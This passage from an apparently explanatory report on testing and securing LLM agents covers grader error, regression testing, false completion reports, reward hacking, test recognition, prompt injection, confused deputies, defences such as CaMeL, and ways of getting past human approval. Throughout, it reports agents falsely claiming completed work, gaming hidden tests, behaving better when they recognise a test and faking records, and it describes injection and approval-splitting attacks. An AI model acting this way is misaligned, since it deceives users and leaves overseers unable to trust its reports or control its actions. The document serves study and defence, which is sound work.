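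Running each task only once is a bigger problem for the third system, Camel, which shops on a simulated website. Even without faults, it solved only 33% to 38% of tasks. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would have failed on a second attempt without any fault, so Camel's scores may overstate the damage the faults did.

### Models as graders

Ordinary code can check whether a payment was correct, but not whether an apology to a customer was polite or a summary was accurate. Developers often have another model grade such outputs against written criteria. The test results then include the grader's errors.

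Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to decide whether GitHub reports described real bugs. On 68 reports that people had labelled, it was right 83% of the time and found 97% of the real bugs, so around ten of its roughly dozen errors were false alarms. In a second check of 68 reports, its labels matched people's 85% of the time. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5 to label how agents responded to faults and report much better agreement with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94.

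A grader can have high accuracy and still miss many failures. Meiklejohn cites 94% accuracy for o1, the model that labelled the MAST traces, yet o1 missed 23% of the failures that people had marked. Accuracy can be high despite these misses because most failure modes are absent from most traces. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a grader that never reported a failure would have been about 85% accurate.

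Developers therefore need to use human-graded examples to measure how often the grader rejects good results and how often it accepts bad ones. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of good results and 20% of bad ones. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, the measured rate will average 87.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%). If the true rate drops to 80%, the measured rate will average 80%. The test then shows a drop of only 7.5 points when the real drop is 10.

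Rare failures are even harder to test for. If the agent fails once in a thousand runs, the same grader will wrongly reject about 50 good results for every bad one the agent produces. Someone has to review all the rejected results, or the developer has to find a check that ordinary code can perform instead.

Agents are also unreliable when they judge their own steps. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) covers agents that operate a website by following a test written in plain language. Occasionally an agent carried out a navigation step incorrectly but judged it successful, and a later check then failed. A developer reading the result could blame the website for the agent's mistake.

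### When the model changes

A software library release usually comes with a version number and a list of changes, so a developer can look up what might break. A model provider may describe a new model in general terms, but it can't list every request the model will handle differently. The provider may also update a model without telling users.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented smart-home agent. When a user says "It's too dark to read", the agent turns on the lights. After an unannounced model update, the agent sometimes asks instead whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Both responses are reasonable and neither causes an error, so conventional monitoring detects nothing. A final-state check of whether the lights are on would detect the change if the developer ran it several times.

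Developers can check whether a change, such as a switch to a new model, has made an agent worse by *regression testing*, which means running the same tests before and after the change. Agents need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80%, a developer needs about 200 runs with each model. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% with the same probability takes about 700. The developer should also compare results task by task, because the average can improve even if a few important tasks now always fail.

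A developer can test a new model by replaying tool results saved from an old run, but the new model may make a call that the recording doesn't contain. Testing the model properly therefore requires a simulated service that can answer any call. If a model grades the results, its version must stay fixed during the comparison, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the agent.

Where the provider allows it, developers can pin a dated version of the model to gain time for testing, but the provider will eventually withdraw that version. A stronger replacement may still be worse at something the system relies on, as GPT-5 was under blind trust.

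### What coverage can mean

Coverage is the fraction of testable items that the tests exercise, so measuring it requires a list of those items. For the harness, the list is its lines and branches, and conventional coverage and mutation testing carry over unchanged. Developers can also list the possible outcomes of each tool call, such as success, an error or a lost reply. Ten tools with five outcomes each make 50 cases, few enough for a test suite to include them all.

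No such list exists for what users may ask or how a model may respond. *FLARE* comes closest by extracting a set of expected behaviours from the agents' definitions. On 16 applications, its tests covered 96.9% of the expected behaviours between agents and 91.1% of those within agents, and revealed 56 new failures. But these percentages are measured against only the behaviours the tool extracted, and *FLARE* notes that nobody has formally described the full range of behaviour of such systems, or even of a single model.

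Sampling can partly replace the missing list. The developer collects real requests and sorts them into categories, for example by language, number of items and missing information. The developer can then estimate how much the sample has missed, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. If 30 of 1,000 requests are each the only one in their category, about 3% of future requests will probably fall into categories missing from the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the categories, and it becomes outdated when users start asking for different things.

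Conventional test coverage does not carry over to open-ended language. A developer can instead report a success rate and the requests it was measured on, such as 970 successes on 1,000 requests drawn at random from last month's customers, and repeat the measurement whenever the model, the prompts or the customers change.

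## Failures that look like success

Testing before release estimates how often an agent will fail. After release, someone also has to notice the runs that fail. Ordinary monitoring detects crashes, error messages and missing replies, but a failed run may produce none of these and end with the agent confidently reporting success. Methods borrowed from auditing can detect many such failures if they use evidence independent of the agent's own account.

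### How running systems notice failure

A program that can't complete an operation usually raises an *exception*, an error signal that interrupts normal work until some part of the program handles it. To detect when the whole program stops, a monitor runs a *health check*, a small request sent every few seconds, and restarts the program if no answer arrives. Timeouts detect individual requests that go unanswered for too long. For data, engineers use a *checksum*, a short number computed from the contents of a file or message. The receiver computes it again, and a different number means the contents have changed.

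Each of these checks covers one component or one connection, and a fault can occur in between. In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark described a network at MIT that used checksums on every link. One of the computers joining the links sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data internally, after one checksum and before the next. The swaps damaged parts of an operating system's source code before anyone noticed. Saltzer, Reed and Clark recommended an *end-to-end check*, in which the receiving program compares the finished file with the original, whatever the links reported.

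Some conventional failures still escape detection. In a *gray failure*, a component works badly while its monitors report that it is healthy. For example, a server may answer health checks immediately but take a minute to answer customers' requests. A few processors also produce wrong results without reporting an error. In 2021, engineers at Facebook described one that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program that used such results as file sizes treated some files as empty and lost them. Data centre operators look for these processors by running calculations with known answers.

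All of these checks carry over to the harness and the tools. They are of little use on the model's own output, because a model that receives nonsense usually writes a plausible continuation instead of raising an exception.

### Wrong output in the right format

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) traces one such failure in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and messages its owner on WhatsApp and Discord. An overnight job asked a model to look for connections among the owner's notes. A malformed character cut one request short, and the server returned an error. The script wrote error messages to the same output as its findings, so the errors went into the findings file. The model that read this file wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had no such crisis.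 The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate output.

Wu analyses 22 failures of this one system between April and June 2026. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. In about 70% of cases, a person noticed the failure by reading what the assistant sent.

Most of the causes were ordinary. In the longest-lasting failure, the operating system had blocked a backup from accessing the disk. The diagnostic tools had no access either, and their empty output looked like a normal result. Wu considers only four of the 22 failures specific to language models and calls them *fail-plausible*, because the system turned an error into believable false content. One of those four may not be specific to language models either, because the false content came from a simple fallback script. When the model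 call failed, the script sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had worked.

These proportions come from a single system, whose owner classified the failures together with Claude, the AI model that also helped build the system and drafted the paper. The collection left out failures that the tests caught, so the tests were bound to look ineffective. Wu also acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

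Agents can also write code that passes the available tests but is insecure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related coding tasks to seven agent frameworks and confirmed this outcome in 170 of 1,030 runs. One task was to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input, which let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

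Reviewing agents didn't stop these 170 failures, though the count would exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and repaired. The rate is a poor guide to current agents because every framework ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. Bai and colleagues found candidate failures partly with a conventional security scanner, which developers could also run before accepting an agent's code.

### Work reported but not done

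An agent's statement that it has finished is generated text like any other. In one run described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Agents in LIMBO also usually reported success after duplicating an action.

False reports are also common when nothing prevents the agent from doing the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. The files always fitted into the model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers had planted defects in some files. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent,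 and used a model to classify the final reports. These are the results for 1,140 runs with 12 models:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

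Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed defects even more often, partly because they made this admission most often in a task whose defects were hard to find. But users of these agents knew that the review was unreliable.

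Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to be long and tedious, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general.

Customer service agents similarly claim to have taken actions that they did not take. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one run, an agent told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. Agents made such false claims in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action should have succeeded, without checking whether it had.

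### Passing the check without doing the task

If a test decides whether the agent has succeeded, the agent may find a way to pass it without doing the work, which can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

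GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 because several of the longest tasks then have no data.

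METR does not consider any of these figures robust measurements, and notes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled experiment that compares coding agents' results on tests they can read with their results on tests they can't. It uses 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For example, one visible database test joins two tables and another groups results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

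Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests the *reward hacking gap*. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed a large share of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those with over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a small part of the variation. Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap.

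Some of these programs were clearly made to fool the tests. One "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table. But an honest programmer would produce the same gap by building features that work separately and fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that the measure partly reflects poor design skills. Both causes are equally bad for a developer who relies on the visible tests.

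### Recognising a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

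Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is about 4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. Running more tests doesn't correct this, because the model still behaves differently in the ones it recognises. Its written reasoning may also understate how often this happens, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

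In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't publish how often this occurred. Recognising an evaluation doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly all the coding models tested tried to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, and some did so while aware that they were in a benchmark.

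Good results are hard to interpret when a model may be hiding its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to detect, because OpenAI would probably detect worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

### Cars, compilers and sales targets

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent for software that recognises when it is being tested. The cars' software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a laboratory test, and turned on full emission controls only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

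Gaming a benchmark has a precedent in compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor. In 2024, SPEC, which publishes a widely used set of processor benchmarks, marked more than 2,600 published results as invalid. Intel's compiler had included an optimization, based on advance knowledge of one benchmark program, that made that program run faster but helped little other software.

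In both cases, engineers wrote the code responsible, so investigators could find it and the company could remove it. No programmer wrote an instruction telling GPT-5.6 Sol to look for hidden tests, so engineers can't remove that behavior by deleting a line of code.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false completion reports. The graders used in training may have rewarded convincing reports of unfinished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. They tested neither explanation, but OpenAI has blamed its graders for false claims that an earlier model, o3, made about its own actions.

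OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Three GPT-5.6 models released after that change still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without making the models honest about tedious ones. Further training against detected cheating could also teach models to hide it, a risk METR describes.

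People who game targets are therefore a closer precedent. Under pressure from sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The incentive led to the fraud without anyone having to design it. Questioning and dismissing staff has no real equivalent for a model, but a harness can record every action an agent takes, which an employer can't do with a person.

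### Remedies borrowed from auditing

An *independent check* compares an agent's claim with records the agent didn't write, such as a retailer's list of orders, much as an auditor confirms a company's balance with its bank. Testers use the same final-state checks before release, and these checks also work on live runs wherever ordinary code can read the result.

Advani has suggestive evidence that false claims of success make up a smaller share of failures when a second party can check the outcome. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the simulated customer can check the state of the phone service, they made up only 3% of failures. In the airline and retail parts, where only the agent can change the records, they made up nearly half. Advani doesn't claim that the customer's access caused the difference, because telecom is the benchmark's only domain of this kind and may differ from the others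 in other ways.

Asking another model to read the transcript is a much weaker check. Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident, whether or not the action had succeeded. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases, trained on labelled runs, scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

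Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that nearly half of the runs it assessed were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could find only about 21% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs. The AUROC scores are a better guide because they don't depend on the proportion of false successes.

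The classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should read, but half of the runs it flagged at this setting were false alarms. It also learns the vocabulary of one business. It scored below 0.7 when trained on airline conversations and used on retail ones, or the reverse.

*Hidden tests* carry over with changes. In *SpecBench*, they revealed failures that the visible tests missed, but hidden tests only detect failures and don't prevent them. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden material from METR's environment, so the tests must be on a machine the agent can't reach. If developers repeatedly choose the agent version with the best hidden score, that score becomes a target too, and they need new tests.

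Auditors also ask for evidence, such as receipts, instead of relying on self-report. A harness can list the files an agent opened and attach the list to its report, which would contradict any false claim to have read them all. The list is informative because agents in the file reviews reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. But Smyth and colleagues used such records only to measure the problem, so the effect of showing them to users is unknown. They also tested requiring agents to delegate work to *subagents* (further agents they start themselves). This increased the number of files opened, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the user.

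The harness must keep these records where the agent can't alter them, because agents sometimes fake them. At least 96 transcripts from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show agents doing this.

Wu reviewed 15 of a system's failures to measure how well its own automatic audits work. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least largely block a repeat of 13 (87%). Most of the misses concerned something nobody had thought to check. Such audits therefore work like regression tests, which protect against known faults.

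An automatic check can stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had run no code for months and passed every time. Engineers can catch this problem by breaking the system on purpose and confirming that the check raises an alarm.

Reading a random sample of finished work remains hard to replace as a way to find failures nobody has thought of. If 5% of an agent's outputs contain errors a reader would notice, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of those outputs. The chance is only about 5% for a failure that affects one output in a thousand.

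### Finding the step that went wrong

Once someone knows that a run failed, they need to find out why. In conventional systems, engineers use *distributed tracing*. Each request gets an identifier, every service that handles it includes the identifier in its log entries, and a tool assembles the entries into one timeline. Tracing carries over to agents because the harness can record each model call, tool call and message in the same way.

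Finding the fault in a trace takes much more work with agents. In a conventional trace, an error message or an unusually slow call often points to it. An agent's trace may contain a hundred pages of reasonable-looking text with one bad decision in it. *Automated failure attribution* uses a model to find that decision.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this. In the simplest, a model reads the whole trace at once. In the second, the model judges one step at a time, given the earlier steps. The third is their own system, AgentScope, which turns the trace into a graph of reasoning and actions. It then prompts a model with specific questions about the graph, such as whether an action matched the plan before it, and selects the most damaging error.

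The table gives the share of failed runs in which each method identified exactly the right step. The ranges cover three models, none of which had access to the correct answer to the agent's task. The first two rows come from Who&When, a public collection of failures labelled by people. The last row comes from AgentErrata, a set of successful runs into which Bi and colleagues inserted errors.

| Failed runs | Whole trace at once | Step by step | AgentScope |
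|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically designed agent teams (126) | 17–27% | 15–34% | 25–37% |
| Hand-built agent teams (58) | 3–5% | 16–24% | 22–26% |
| Inserted errors (303) | 1–3% | 1–18% | 30–35% |

AgentScope's clearest advantage is on the data its own developers made. On Who&When, GPT-5.1 did about as well as AgentScope, or slightly better, when it simply judged each step in turn. If a guess within three steps of an inserted error counts as correct, AgentScope's accuracy on those errors rises to about 50% with the two GPT models, which at least narrows down where a person has to look.

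Errors are much harder to locate in long traces. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy of about 15% for earlier methods on traces of 10 steps and nearly 0% on traces of about 100. Its method maps the dependencies between steps, then examines the steps around the suspected error. The paper reports that this improves accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

Identifying the step responsible for a failure is difficult partly because there is more than one way to define it. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one, so their answers can differ and both be reasonable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* showed that human annotators also disagree about which step is responsible.

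Naming the type of failure is somewhat easier than finding the step. On the inserted errors, AgentScope's answers included the correct type, out of ten, in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a model that read the whole trace. This measure is lenient because AgentScope could name several types and only one had to be correct.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well models identify the 14 failure modes of MAST. Scores are F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of reports that were correct, averaged over the modes, with 1 as a perfect score. A small model scored 0.173 from the trace alone and 0.350 when it also knew how the agents were connected and which failures are common in such teams. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 from the trace alone and 0.399 with the extra information. The small model is a cheaper alternative,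 but neither model is accurate enough for its diagnoses to guide repairs without a person checking them.

A developer can test a suspected cause by experiment. Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, but they use a model to predict what the correction would have done. If the harness has logged the run and can restore the outside services to their earlier state, it can instead correct the step and continue the run from there. As with injected faults, this takes several runs with and without the correction.

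## Permissions, untrusted text and containment

A trace can show which step caused a failure, but only after the agent has taken it. Security engineers limit the damage in advance by restricting what a program can reach and by isolating programs they don't trust. Permissions work for agents if ordinary software enforces them. Protecting against malicious input is harder, because a model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those in an e-mail it is reading. Isolation also needs more careful planning than usual, because an agent that can't finish its task may try to escape its isolated environment.

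### A compiler that overwrote the bills

Under *least privilege*, a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that summarises invoices needs to read the inbox but not to make payments. The principle carries over to agents unchanged because the harness can enforce it without relying on the model, by leaving out the payment tool.

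A program can use a permission it needs for its own work on behalf of someone who doesn't have that permission. Norm Hardy named this problem the *confused deputy* in 1988, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory, which also contained the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine whose permission should apply.

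Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to give for that file.

Agents can become confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to list everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. The remedy carries over unchanged from established software engineering. The harness runs each query with the permissions of the person who asked, so the database rejects this one whatever the model outputs.

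### An invoice that asks for payment

Prompt injection is harder to stop, because the request comes from the author of a text and not from the agent's user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could happen with two agents:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the messages contains a sentence asking for a payment.
3. The agent treats the sentence as part of its job and passes it to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the user only wanted a summary.
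4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

The e-mail's sender had no authority over the user's money, but the agents did. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Running the agents with the user's permissions doesn't help, because the user is allowed to make payments. The bank can confirm who is making the request, but it can't tell that an e-mail prompted it.

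A programmer could have fixed Hardy's compiler by changing its code. A model's decision depends on the wording of its entire prompt and can vary between runs, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. An injected request also looks like ordinary prose rather than a system command.

An established remedy does fix the third step. A program that delegates to another can pass on a narrower permission than its own, in this case permission only to read the invoices. The finance agent then can't make a payment, even if the model attempts one. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tests this approach on agents and stresses that the mechanism is classical.

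*DelegateGuard* also proves that a permission check can't prevent a leak through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can read if the check ignores the content and amount of what the agent sends. For example, an agent that answers customers' e-mails needs permission to write to them. If an injected sentence asks it to include another customer's address in a reply, such a check will let the reply through. Stopping this requires checking the content as well.

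Permissions also have to apply throughout a run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work, and that subagents may keep running after someone stops their supervisor. A harness that checks permissions only at the start misses both cases.

Zhang's Agent libOS checks permissions at each action, outside the model. An agent can write itself new tools during a run, but this doesn't give it access to anything new. In Zhang's own evaluation of 33 tasks, the system allowed no unauthorised actions and blocked no authorised ones. Zhang claims that the system limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but not that it eliminates prompt injection.

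### Why the database comparison misleads

SQL injection is the obvious precedent for prompt injection. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a recruitment website builds a command by taking whatever an applicant types in the name field and pasting it into "find the applicant called ...". If the applicant types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it.

The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it can never run the name as a command.

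David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV asking for approval. The harness can label the CV as data, but the model still receives the label, the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

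Developers can train a model to prioritise its user's instructions, mark outside text more clearly or filter out suspicious sentences. These measures make an injection less likely to work but don't rule it out. If an injection works once in a thousand attempts, someone who sends ten thousand e-mails can expect about ten successes. A parameterised query has no such failure rate, because the database never parses the name as a command. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there may never be a complete remedy.

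Agents often need to follow instructions in the text they read, whereas a database never needs to run an applicant's name as a command. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a benchmark. For example, an agent buying shoes may reach a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, and it couldn't finish the purchase if it ignored every outside instruction. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide which outside instructions to follow.

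The comparison still helps explain the cause, since both problems come from mixing instructions and data, but it misleads developers who expect a similar fix inside the model. David C recommends restricting the system with ordinary software instead, and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent reading a supplier's e-mail could then do only what the supplier could do, which doesn't include spending the user's money.

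He also warns that developers may be slow to respond. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on SQL and few had added protections.

### Planning before reading

Willison also proposed a two-model design, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. One model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and returns only values such as a date or an amount.

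Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks CaMeL to summarise this month's invoices and send the summary to an accountant named Ana. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. It fetches the invoices, extracts the supplier and amount from each, and e-mails the list to Ana.
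2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. For each invoice, the interpreter asks the reading model for the supplier and the amount.
4. The interpreter records where every value came from. Before it sends the e-mail, it checks a rule, for example that the recipient's address came from the user's contacts and not from an invoice.

If an invoice contains a request for payment, nothing happens, because the program has no payment step and the reading model can't add one. The fourth step is *information-flow control*, a technique much older than language models. CaMeL's interpreter separates commands from data, so the model doesn't have to.

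The protection covers actions better than content. A misleading invoice could still make the reading model report the wrong amount, and Ana would receive that amount in the summary. Someone also has to write the rules in the fourth step and get them right.

### The cost in completed tasks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks. These are the costs of some of the defences on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, when nobody was attacking the agent:

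| Defence | How it works | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, ProtectAI | Filter out suspicious text | A quarter to a half on every model |
| DRIFT | Sets a plan in advance and has a model review departures from it | 18 points with GPT-4o-mini, 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with rules that it updates during the run | Up to 7 points |
| ROPE | Traces important values back to the user | Up to 7 points |
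| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks where values came from | The largest loss on four of five models |

ROPE's result needs confirmation from others, because Ma also led its development.

AgentDojo probably understates how often agents fail when they have to plan in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. An agent asked to pay a bill, for example, can plan from the start to read the file and then send the money. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require a change of plan, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues report that CaMeL and DRIFT completed so many fewer tasks there that neither was ready for practical use. Progent also did much worse there than on simpler tasks, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools.

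Sagas have the same difficulty with agents, since nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take. The tasks that are hardest to plan also seem to need the most protection. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeed most often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list, and less often when the request specifies the action.

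Separating commands from data therefore carries over only through changes to the software around the model, not within the model itself, and only for tasks that can be planned from the user's request alone. For more open-ended tasks, developers currently must either accept some risk or give the agent few permissions.

### What Microsoft calls novel

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy that divides agent failures into novel and existing ones. Novel failures are unique to agents and had not been observed in other generative AI. Existing failures had been observed in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The taxonomy does not compare agents with ordinary software, so a failure can count as novel even if banks have dealt with it for decades.

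*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar baseline. It describes failures of agent teams as new because a single agent can't have them. One of these is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found much the same problem in conventional programs in 1986.

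Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents. The precedents in the table are this report's own judgements, except for the confused deputy, which Microsoft itself mentions.

| Added category | What happens | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A third-party component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Malicious software packages |
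| Goal hijacking | Text that looks like part of the task redirects the agent to another goal | A fraudster's plausible request to an employee |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and another agent accepts the claim | The confused deputy |
| Visual attack | Text or images on a screen mislead an agent that operates it | Deceptive web pages aimed at people |
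| Session contamination | Early input influences later steps, though no single step looks wrong | A swindler who slowly gains someone's trust |
| Abuse of MCP and plug-ins | A malicious tool server overrides a trusted one | Malicious browser extensions |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools or approval rules | Error messages that expose a system's internals |

Every row has a reasonably close precedent, though some precedents involve people instead of software. The main difference is the means of attack. A conventional scanner can compare the code in a malicious software package with known examples, but it may find nothing wrong with a malicious tool description, which may contain only a sentence in English. Version control and signatures still help with tool descriptions.

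Some of the categories also reflect growing use. Microsoft cites 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025, a year after the protocol appeared.

The tests suggest that a failure's novelty is a poor guide to its risk. The most consistently exploited failure was bypassing human approval, which the team had classed in 2025 as an existing failure rather than a new one. Prompt injection through outside content and planting false memories were also frequent, and the team had also classed both as existing. Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words and publishes no counts, so the size of the differences is unknown.

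### Asking a person first

Many agents must get a person's approval for important actions, much as a bank requires a manager to sign off a large transfer. Microsoft's testers got around this by taking advantage of people who had received many requests and stopped reading them carefully. They also exploited the fact that some systems let the model decide when to request approval, which it didn't always do. In other cases, they split an action into small steps that each seemed too minor to need approval.

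If a company requires approval for payments above $100, an agent can spend $900 without approval by making ten payments of $90. To prevent this, the harness can add up related payments, as banks do to detect split transactions, and request approval when the total passes the limit.

Microsoft recommends that software, not the model, decide when to ask for approval. The approval screen should describe the tool calls that will run, because the agent's description may leave out important details. Actions that are hard to undo should require stricter approval, and a sudden rise in requests should trigger an alarm.

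Approval steps carry over with these changes, but they provide weak protection on their own. In Zhang's system, a person's approval is one condition among several and can't replace a missing permission. An agent that only has permission to read invoices can't make a payment, even if a tired employee clicks "approve".

### Barriers against accidents and against a search

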